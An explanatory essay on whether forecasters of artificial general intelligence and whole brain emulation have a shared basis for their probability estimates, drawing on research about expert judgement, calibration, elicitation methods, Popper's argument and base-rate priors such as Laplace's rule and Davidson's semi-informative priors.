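# Do AGI and brain emulation researchers have a shared basis for their probability estimates?

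## What is being estimated, and what a shared basis would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whole brain emulation (WBE), a separate but related project, aims to make a working software copy of a particular brain. Researchers in both fields often estimate probabilities about the future of their work, and governments and investors use these estimates to plan.

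Those numbers can differ by decades. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a standing group of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and practised forecasters who answer new questions every month. It was asked about AGI in the spring of 2026, and its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives the median expert's date as 2050, provided that AGI comes this century. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A month earlier Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had told reporters at the launch of a new model that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

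### One word, several targets

The three statements concern different things. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", neither of which can be checked. Hassabis's definition is firmer. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, gives it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The panel's organisers set precise criteria. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.

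Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, collect the definitions in circulation. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.) A few of them show how far the bar moves:

| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AGI, as RAND uses it | The system does most economically valuable work at or above human level, across many domains |
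| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in an early survey | It carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
| HLMI, in later surveys | Machines outperform people at every task |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | It matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI | It changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

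Another definition in the review draws on psychometrics, dividing general intelligence into ten domains and scoring a system against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. This treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, but it's still a problem that AI systems are much better in some domains than in others. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

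The review's most useful distinction is between three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people later put it to work in widely used products; and later still it begins to measurably affect productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist and economists when its effects will appear, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. How long the stages take is also disputed. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity in American factories, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

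Hassabis's date is for the first stage. The panel's date requires a product on the market at a tolerable price. It also requires agreement among the panelists, because the organisers asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. These requirements put the panel's date later than the first appearance of the same capability in a laboratory.

The 2050 figure is also conditional, which is easy to miss when it is quoted. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach such agreement before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only around 2057. These figures are rough, since the medians of separate answers need not match any one person's view. Hassabis gave no probability for his two to three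 years. He might have meant an even chance or near certainty, which would call for very different plans.

Definitions therefore account for part of the gap between 2029 and 2050, but probably not all of it, since a price cap and a sales launch seem unlikely to take twenty years by themselves. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that, across the field, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions about dates and dangers.

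### What would count as an emulated brain

Brain emulation is defined more tightly than AGI, but it has no fixed level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes it as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Matching those dynamics distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory where the brain had stored it, or report that it was missing. To count as "whole", an emulation must include at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

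Brain emulation requires recording a living brain's activity, mapping its structure after death, and running the resulting model with a real or simulated body. As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams for the worm and the adult fruit fly, but the largest volume of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about a cubic millimetre.

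The phrase "a chosen level" is loose because specialists disagree about which level a faithful copy needs. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or the model might have to include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, or the states of individual molecules. Two people can therefore give different years for "whole brain emulation" because one of them has in mind a model that needs a far larger computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the field's goals, so even a complete poll would collect few independent opinions.

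### Four questions about the outcome

The researchers give estimates for four different questions, although dates get most of the attention. An answer to any of the four is a development outcome.

One question is whether AGI or brain emulation will happen, and when. Another is how machines will come to have general intelligence. Engineers might design it without copying a brain (de novo AI), borrow some of the brain's working principles (neuromorphic AI), or emulate a brain. Within de novo AI, researchers also disagree about whether present methods will reach general intelligence with more computing power and data or whether somebody must invent something new. Sarma and colleagues consider this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

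Another question is which company or state will do it, and whether one project will pull far ahead or many will arrive together. The last question is what the consequences will be, from economic growth to catastrophe, and how fast they will unfold. These two questions are linked. If AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into weeks, a single laboratory could leave everyone else behind before outsiders notice, whereas gradual progress would give rivals and governments time to react.

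The answer to one question can depend on the answers to others, so two forecasters can agree on the overall risk while disagreeing about the estimates behind it. For example, one forecaster might think de novo AI has a 90% chance of coming first and emulation 10%, with a 20% risk of disaster if AI comes first and 5% if emulation does. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5%, or 18.5%. Another forecaster could give each route a 50% chance, put the risks at 30% and 7%, and also arrive at 18.5%.

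### What a probability means for something that happens once

The probability of AGI can't be found by counting outcomes over many trials, as with coin tosses, because AGI will arrive at most once. It is usually interpreted as a degree of belief, which a choice between bets can reveal. Someone who gives 80% to AGI before 2100 should be indifferent between a prize that depends on AGI arriving by then and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn with 80 red balls in a hundred. The rules of probability constrain such beliefs, for instance by ruling out a higher probability for AGI by 2039 than by 2050, but a person can follow these rules without having any evidence about AGI.

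Probability estimates can be checked against the world through calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and the set has to be fairly large to measure it. Out of twenty events at 70%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually see twelve to sixteen occur, a range too wide to tell 70% from 60%. A single event provides much less evidence. If AGI does arrive before 2100, a person who said 80% will look better than one who said 40%, but only in having given the outcome twice the probability.

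A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so forecasters have no track record on that question. They do have records on narrower questions, such as whether a model will reach a certain test score within the year. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

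### What forecasters could have in common

If we can't yet check probability estimates against the outcome, we need another reason to trust them. Forecasters could share four things that would justify that trust.

The most familiar shared basis is a base rate. Two motor insurers with the same figures on how often 19-year-olds crash will quote similar premiums to a 19-year-old neither has met. A base rate is calculated from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and the insurers agree largely because they use the same class.

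Forecasters may instead share a model. Two harbour offices that put the same local measurements into the same tidal equations will get the same time for high water, and if they don't, someone can find the error. Forecasters who only pool their evidence share less. Doctors who review one patient's scans and blood tests together may still disagree about the outlook, but they are judging the same evidence, and each knows what the others have seen.

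A record of past estimates, scored against outcomes, can show how far to trust new ones without any theory. For example, a customer who can compare a garage's last two hundred repair estimates with the final bills knows how far to trust the next estimate, even without knowing how the mechanic arrived at it.

Weather forecasters have all of these: decades of local climate records, physical equations that every major centre uses in some form, observations that countries exchange daily, and a daily check of the previous day's forecast against the actual weather. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting to climate projection in its early days. They write that weather forecasting has competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement behind it, while AGI forecasting has a handful of models, most built by a single person or team, which outsiders have not systematically tried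 to reproduce.

The first project of its kind may have none of the four. Suppose a town plans to dig a tunnel with a machine that nobody has used before. Its engineers could take a base rate from earlier tunnels, from large public works, or from the first uses of other new machines, and each class would suggest a different finishing date. They have no tested model of the machine, its maker may keep the trial results private, and nobody has a track record of predicting such jobs. The engineers can still estimate a date, and may even agree on one.

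AGI forecasters are somewhat better placed than those engineers. They can all see measured trends in the computing power that goes into new models and in what the models can do, but they have no agreed rule for using those trends to predict the year AGI will arrive.

### Agreement, accuracy and private information

Whether researchers agree, whether they are right, and whether they know something outsiders don't are separate questions. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

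Practitioners can agree and still be wrong, even about their own work. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same people can also share an error, which would look like consensus in a survey.

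Conversely, forecasters who predict the near future about equally well can disagree about distant dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people predicted AI's results for that year. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Both groups evidently knew a good deal about the near future. Epoch AI suggests that some of the disagreement about distant dates is about what test scores mean, with some forecasters treating a rising score as a step towards general intelligence and others treating it mostly as better performance on the test.

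Whether an estimate reflects private information depends on where it came from, and the number alone doesn't show this. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds on an event, and each then learns something that favours it by three to two, so both say 60%. If they learned two independent things, someone who hears both estimates should multiply the odds to get nine to four, or about 69%. If they read the same memo, the combined estimate should still be 60%, because the second forecast adds no information.

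This problem is especially acute with forecasts from company leaders. They see unreleased models and internal results, so their dates could reflect evidence that no outside panel has. But Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about dates, and outsiders can't directly tell how much of an estimate like "two to three years" is based on the internal results.

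## When experts' probability judgements can be trusted

Seeing internal results helps forecasters only if they have learned what such results usually lead to. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in many professions and found that people learn to judge well at some tasks but not at others, however long they work at them.

### Tasks that produce skill

By the early 1990s, research on experts had reached conflicting conclusions. Psychologists who studied chess masters and physicists were impressed by them, but those who studied clinical psychologists were not, because simple statistical formulas had beaten the clinicians' forecasts in nearly all of about twenty early comparisons. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that the conclusions differed because the researchers had studied different kinds of work. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts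 performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly.

Shanteau attributed the difference to features of the task. A soil judge examines a sample that doesn't change during the examination, and can practise hundreds of times and learn the right answer from a laboratory. A stockbroker deals with a market that moves as other people react to it. Shanteau lists ten such features, and the availability of feedback is among the most important.

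Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on experts' errors, and Gary Klein, known for his on the skilled judgement of firefighters and nurses, set out to map their disagreements and found few. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept expert intuition as skilled when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for present signs to indicate what will follow, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through practice and feedback. For example, some neonatal intensive care nurses could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive. They had seen many sick infants, and the illness does produce early signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature when researchers interviewed the nurses.

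Feedback doesn't help experts if what they are predicting has no regular pattern. A share trader learns the result of every trade, but if public information could reliably predict a share's rise, the price would already reflect it. In a later handbook review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler likewise hold that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

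An expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out, even after he learned from the training school's figures that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein add that people tend to be too confident when their evidence is flimsy but repetitive. An AGI researcher who hears ten colleagues give the same date for AGI may become too confident in it for this reason.

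### What happened when political experts gave numbers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known test of expert forecasting as a book in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Questions usually had three possible answers, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

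The experts in Tetlock's study typically had a doctorate and twelve years' experience. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, that they barely beat a rule giving each answer a one-in-three chance and lost to simple formulas that projected the recent past forward. They were no more accurate within their own subject than outside it. They did clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which popular accounts of the study tend to leave out.

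Kahneman and Klein concluded from this study that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. The data don't support that conclusion, since nearly all the questions covered one, three or five years, and the experts answered anonymously, with no prize for accuracy. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that the original study had no evidence on longer periods, and they provide some.

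In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked small groups which countries would declare and test nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group forecast changes to national borders as well. By 2022 the answers were known, and the researchers graded the forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

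On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. A person who gave every country the same chance, equal to the true overall frequency, would have scored about 0.078. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. The samples were tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, of whom 15 counted as nuclear specialists. Still, specialist knowledge seems able to help with 25-year forecasts on some subjects. It may have helped on nuclear weapons because a weapons programme has to pass through slow physical steps that a specialist can learn to recognise. The nuclear specialists could also learn from earlier cases, since at least five countries had built the bomb before 1988.

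There is little other evidence on this. In *How feasible is long range forecasting* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found that most were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

### The checklist applied to three forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, applied Shanteau's features to predicted dates for human-level AI. The only feature clearly in the forecasters' favour was that people expect and allow some errors. Armstrong and Sotala considered the lack of feedback especially serious, and the published dates were as scattered as the checklist would lead one to expect. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, kept that verdict but added that individual forecasters can improve their position by changing how they work.

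Whether experts' probability judgements can be trusted also depends on what they are forecasting. Predicting next year's score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, is very different from predicting AGI or the first emulation of a human brain. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Feature that helps experts | Next year's benchmark score | Arrival of AGI | First human brain emulation |
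|---|---|---|---|
| The object of judgement stays still | Mostly: the test is fixed, though models change | No: systems and definitions both change | Partly: brains stay the same, instruments improve |
| It is a thing, not behaviour | Mostly | Partly: investors and governments matter too | Mostly, though funding matters |
| Experts see the same thing | Yes: scores are public | No | Partly: they dispute the level of detail |
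| The problem is fairly predictable | Yes, over a year | Unknown | In some parts |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes, with every new model | No | No, but smaller brains come first |
| Feedback is available | Within a year | Only from missed dates | Possibly, from smaller brains |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes, from past scores | In part | Largely, for a given level of detail |
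| The problem splits into parts | To some extent | Yes, but experts dispute the parts | Yes: recording, mapping, running |
| Decision aids are common | Yes: public trend data | No: a few little-tested models | No |

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are a better guide to the differences between the columns than a count of the favourable rows, which would mislead because the features overlap and some matter far more than others.

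Someone who forecasts benchmark scores meets both conditions fairly well. The main difficulty is that the tests soon become too easy. Sarma and colleagues note that models reached near-perfect scores within months on many tests meant to challenge them for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scores rose from about 8% for an early model to 37% for a leading one by early 2026. Once a test is nearly solved, forecasters have to move to a new one, which has no past scores to extrapolate from.

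AGI forecasting fails the learning condition. People whose predicted dates have passed did get feedback, but it came late and showed only that the date was too early. Nobody knows whether AGI meets the regularity condition. Something measurable today might reliably precede AGI, but we can't confirm what it is until AGI has arrived at least once.

Disputes about AGI's consequences are, if anything, further from objective analysis. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society disagree mostly about the philosophy and history of technological change, and less about the machines. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists discuss threats to humanity, including AI, with generalists who had outstanding forecasting records. The participants had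 four months and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's estimates much. That should have been enough time to find a simple mistake or a missing fact if one had caused the disagreement.

Brain emulation falls in between. Researchers can practise on worms, flies and mice before they attempt a person, and they could check their predictions against each finished emulation. But they have had little of this feedback so far, since by late 2025 no one had fully emulated even a worm.

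Calculation helps, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend explicit models over bare opinion. But they also show that a calculated AGI forecast can still depend on judgement, so the psychology of gut feeling remains relevant. Suppose an expert says that AI will match people when computers reach a certain speed, and predicts the date from the trend in computer speeds. The trend may be reliable, but the claim that this speed is enough still rests on the expert's opinion.

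Dividing a question into parts, which they also recommend, can inflate probability estimates. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then asked about more detailed scenarios that covered the same possibilities. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should. For the detailed scenarios, Collins reports, they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the flexible thinkers who had otherwise been the best forecasters. Each scenario seemed more likely once it was spelled out. An AGI forecaster who lists many routes to success could overestimate the total probability in the same way.

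### What formal elicitation adds

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. Analysts define the quantity exactly, review the evidence with each expert and ask what could make the answer wrong. They often ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the central one, because people tend to stay too close to the first number they think of.

The procedure can also expose inconsistent beliefs. If an event has the same chance *f* every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

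1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use this formula to check long-range forecasts, because people often underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. A 5% chance of AGI each year comes to 40% over ten years and 72% over twenty-five. An expert who says "5% a year" but only "30% within twenty-five years" needs to change one of the numbers or explain why the yearly chance will fall.

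A consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong, so the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts. In his method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), each expert answers test questions as well as the real ones. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, meant to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding the true answer. If an expert is calibrated, then over twenty questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

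The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by saying "between zero and a billion". The expert's weight in the final answer is

weight = calibration × information

or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration dominates in practice. Take an expert with four of the twenty answers outside the stated ranges, two on each side, and the rest split evenly around the middle value. That expert has a calibration score of about 0.62. With eight answers outside, four on each side, the score drops to about 0.006, a hundred times lower. Narrower ranges can rarely make up for that, and a common cut-off of 0.05 would remove the expert altogether. Seniority and fame don't enter into it.

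To use the method for AGI, an analyst would need test questions from the same field. Experts could estimate the unpublished scores of a finished model, the computing power of the next large training run, or the length of programming task a new system will be able to complete. For brain emulation, they could estimate the error rate of software that traces neurons through brain images, or the cost of mapping another cubic millimetre. A harder question is how well a model of a worm will predict movements its builders haven't seen.

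Good answers to such questions would justify giving more weight to AGI dates only if the skill carries over to them. Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. The winning team put its top 2% of forecasters into elite groups, and they stayed ahead the following year instead of slipping back towards the average. But the questions were of the same kind in both years, about topics such as oil prices and changes of leader.

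The 25-year forecasts offer a little evidence on whether short-range skill extends to longer horizons. Errors grew about two and a half times faster on borders, where specialists had no advantage even at short range, than on nuclear weapons, where they had one. So short-range success may be a useful sign of long-range skill when the question stays the same as the horizon lengthens. For AGI, the short-range question is whether it will arrive this year. For decades anyone could have answered that correctly by saying no, so a correct answer is little evidence of skill.

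Scores on related questions might not settle much either. In Epoch AI's comparison, forecasters who expected early dates and those who expected late ones predicted the 2025 test results about equally well. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on those results would therefore leave the disagreement over dates roughly unchanged, though it could still help identify individuals who deserve less attention.

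Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run elicitations with climate scientists, defends the practice in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014) but warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. Before an elicitation starts, Morgan therefore also wants to check that the experts can make the prediction. Morgan would ask climate scientists for the average temperature in 150 years, given a stated path for greenhouse gases and other factors that drive warming, because well-tested physics connects those factors to temperature, but is much less willing to ask anyone for the size of the world economy then.

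By that standard, it is reasonable to ask a microscopist how long it would take to scan a human brain with a thousand machines of a given type, but not when governments will pay for those machines. Predictions of when AGI will arrive also combine technical and political questions. An elicitation could separate them by asking what a model will be able to do if its developers have a hundred times more computing power.

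Morgan also cautions against averaging the judgements of experts who have different theories of how a system works. Suppose some researchers think present methods will produce AGI by 2032, while others think it needs an undiscovered idea and expect it in 2080. The average of the two dates is 2056, which neither group expects. A planner would do better to keep both answers and look for evidence that favours one theory.

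### Whether feedback on the parts is enough

People who build AI systems can reply that they get constant feedback from hundreds of training runs, though they may never have seen AGI arrive. Brain-mapping laboratories similarly know how fast their microscopes work and how often their software makes mistakes.

This reply is sound for the parts themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also describe scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and its computing power and data. Each doubling of one of these inputs improves performance by a roughly constant fraction. An engineer who has compared many small training runs with the larger ones that followed has worked in a regular environment and had a chance to learn from it, so their estimate for the next run deserves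 more trust than an outsider's.

Forecasting AGI is harder than forecasting the next training run. Scaling laws mostly concern a model's average error on its training task, so somebody still has to judge what a lower error will allow the model to do, and whether those abilities add up to general intelligence. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who knew fires well but had had no opportunity to learn how a skyscraper would behave when its structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

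Brain mapping specialists have a similar gap in their knowledge. A whole human brain has roughly 1.2 million times the volume of the cubic millimetre that researchers have mapped in fine detail, so mapping capacity has to double about twenty times. That would take twenty years at one doubling a year, or sixty at one every three years. Specialists who follow the instruments closely have information about which pace is more likely, but they can't learn from their experience with microscopes whether the finished map would contain enough detail to emulate a brain.

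Builders' experience has misled them before. Armstrong and colleagues discuss the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers included the founder of information theory and the designer of an early commercial computer, so they had direct feedback on what computers could do. They also divided the problem sensibly. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time, but it was badly wrong. The organisers had learned from mathematics and logic, where computers were already impressive, and lacked similar experience with ordinary language that would have shown them how much harder it was.

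Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs only effort and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. They think people predict grind fairly well, and that brain emulation is one of the few routes whose supporters make a convincing case that grind will be enough. They use the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of insight because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when somebody would prove it. AGI builders could argue that AI systems with enough computing power will supply some of the missing ideas, which would turn part of the insight into grind. But they would still need to know which ideas are missing and how much computing power each will take before they could use that argument to predict a date for AGI.

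## Whether breakthroughs can be given probabilities

It may be impossible in principle to list the ideas still needed to build AGI, because anyone who could fully describe a missing idea would already have it. The philosopher Karl Popper used a similar argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against attempts, especially Marxist ones, to derive the course of history from scientific laws. If the argument also applies to technology, it casts doubt on any probability estimate for AGI or brain emulation, even one that many researchers agree on.

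### What Popper's argument rules out

In outline, Popper argued as follows:

- The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
- Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper thought it obvious that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but didn't regard this as a proof, according to Naimisha Forest's essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, which quotes the preface to Popper's book. In a later book he tried to prove that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

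Some forecasts depend on new knowledge much more than others. They depend on it entirely when the predicted advance requires an undiscovered idea, and hardly at all when it requires only more work by known methods, such as mapping more brain tissue.

The claim that nobody can predict new knowledge is ambiguous. Predicting the content of a discovery in detail amounts to making it, but people can predict that somebody will make it. In 2020, a mathematician could have bet that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by 2030 without knowing how to prove it. The bet would have won, because Alpöge and the AI company Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of people who foresaw television in the early twentieth century but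 did not know how to build a set.

The same article also objects more directly that Popper's definition doesn't show there will be any future knowledge. He defines it as what people will know later but don't know now, which implies only that nobody has it now. Similarly, a teacher could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to questions they can't answer, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains such questions. The article still says that many surprises are to be expected, because there have been many before. That is a reasonable argument from experience, but not the strictly logical one that Popper wanted.

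Even if predictors can't work out their own future results, they can still assign probabilities to them. For example, it is reasonable to give the next unknown digit of pi a 10% chance of being 7, because the ten digits have appeared about equally often so far. A probability for AGI also needs a basis, and Popper's argument doesn't show whether one exists.

Popper also accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought unconditional long-range predictions, such as those of eclipses, could work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. "A model with ten times the computing power will pass this test" is a conditional prediction, whereas "AGI by 2040" is not. His argument is most damaging to forecasts of the route to AGI, because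 a forecaster who says which method will work has to say something about the missing ideas.

### Uncertainties without numbers

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each published a book arguing that some uncertainties have no numerical probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, Knight used "risk" only for chances that people can calculate, as with dice, or measure over many similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a new factory has no such set of similar cases, and Knight called this situation "uncertainty".

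Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. The evidence doesn't always fix a number, or even show which of two outcomes is more likely. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no right answer about whether to expect rain. In 1937 he applied this to the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention, and wrote: "We simply do not know."

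Frank Ramsey, a younger colleague of Keynes at Cambridge, replied in 1926 that bets reveal degrees of belief, and we could get a probability for AGI from almost anyone by offering them a choice of bets. But Knight and Keynes asked whether the evidence supports one number over another. If two researchers with the same evidence say 5% and 50%, and neither has made a mistake, we learn more about the researchers than about AGI from their numbers.

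### How one history gives several probabilities

A base rate would give such a number some support, but it depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A rule devised by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how serious it can be. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally plausible. After *n* failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

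1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a failed trial, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of AGI within 20 years is 1 − 71/91, or about 22%. Counting months instead of years makes almost no difference.

If a trial is instead a fixed amount of computing effort, and the next two years will use as much as all the years before them, then *n* failures so far will be followed by another *n* trials. The chance of success is 1 − (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which for any large *n* is about 50%, within two years instead of twenty. Only the definition of a trial has changed. The starting date also matters. A forecaster who counts each year since 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, as a trial has only 14 failures and gets a 57% chance of success within 20 years.

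Past failures can at least show that some choices of unit are bad. If total computing effort had quadrupled every year since 2010, roughly as the computing power behind leading models has, applying the rule to units of effort would have given AGI a 75% chance each year. The chance of fifteen failures in a row would have been about one in a billion. Counting calendar years fits the record better, but it still implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research.

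Brain emulation has even fewer comparable cases to count, and the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg has remarked that its reference class will appear too late to help with estimates.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's approach but dropped the 50% chance on the first trial. Davidson instead sets a first-trial probability of 1/*X*. In the simplest version, the chance of AGI in the next *m* years after *n* failed years becomes

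*m*/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2, which gives the 22% in the example above. The probability falls to 11% if *X* is 100, 5% if *X* is 300 (Davidson's central value), and 2% if *X* is 1,000.

To choose *X*, Davidson considered several reference classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. These led to a range of 100 to 1,000, though Davidson called the reasoning only suggestive and wanted more empirical work on it.

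The report also tries other definitions of a trial. For researchers' time and for computing power, a trial is a percentage increase in the total used so far, not a fixed amount, so rapid growth no longer makes success almost certain within a year or two. The definition still matters a good deal, as Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036 show:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
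|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in researchers' time | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's central estimate combines the rows by giving each definition a weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. It then shifts the weights towards the versions that gave the failures up to 2020 the highest probability. The result is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Davidson says the starting weights come from intuition, so the method still depends on judgement, but it shows where that judgement enters and how much it changes the answer.

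Decades without AGI are weak evidence that it is far off, and this conclusion holds up fairly well across these choices. To put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, a person would have to have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson deliberately made the estimates without considering what AI systems can do. He meant them as a starting point, so anyone using the 8% today should first revise it to account for several years of rapid progress.

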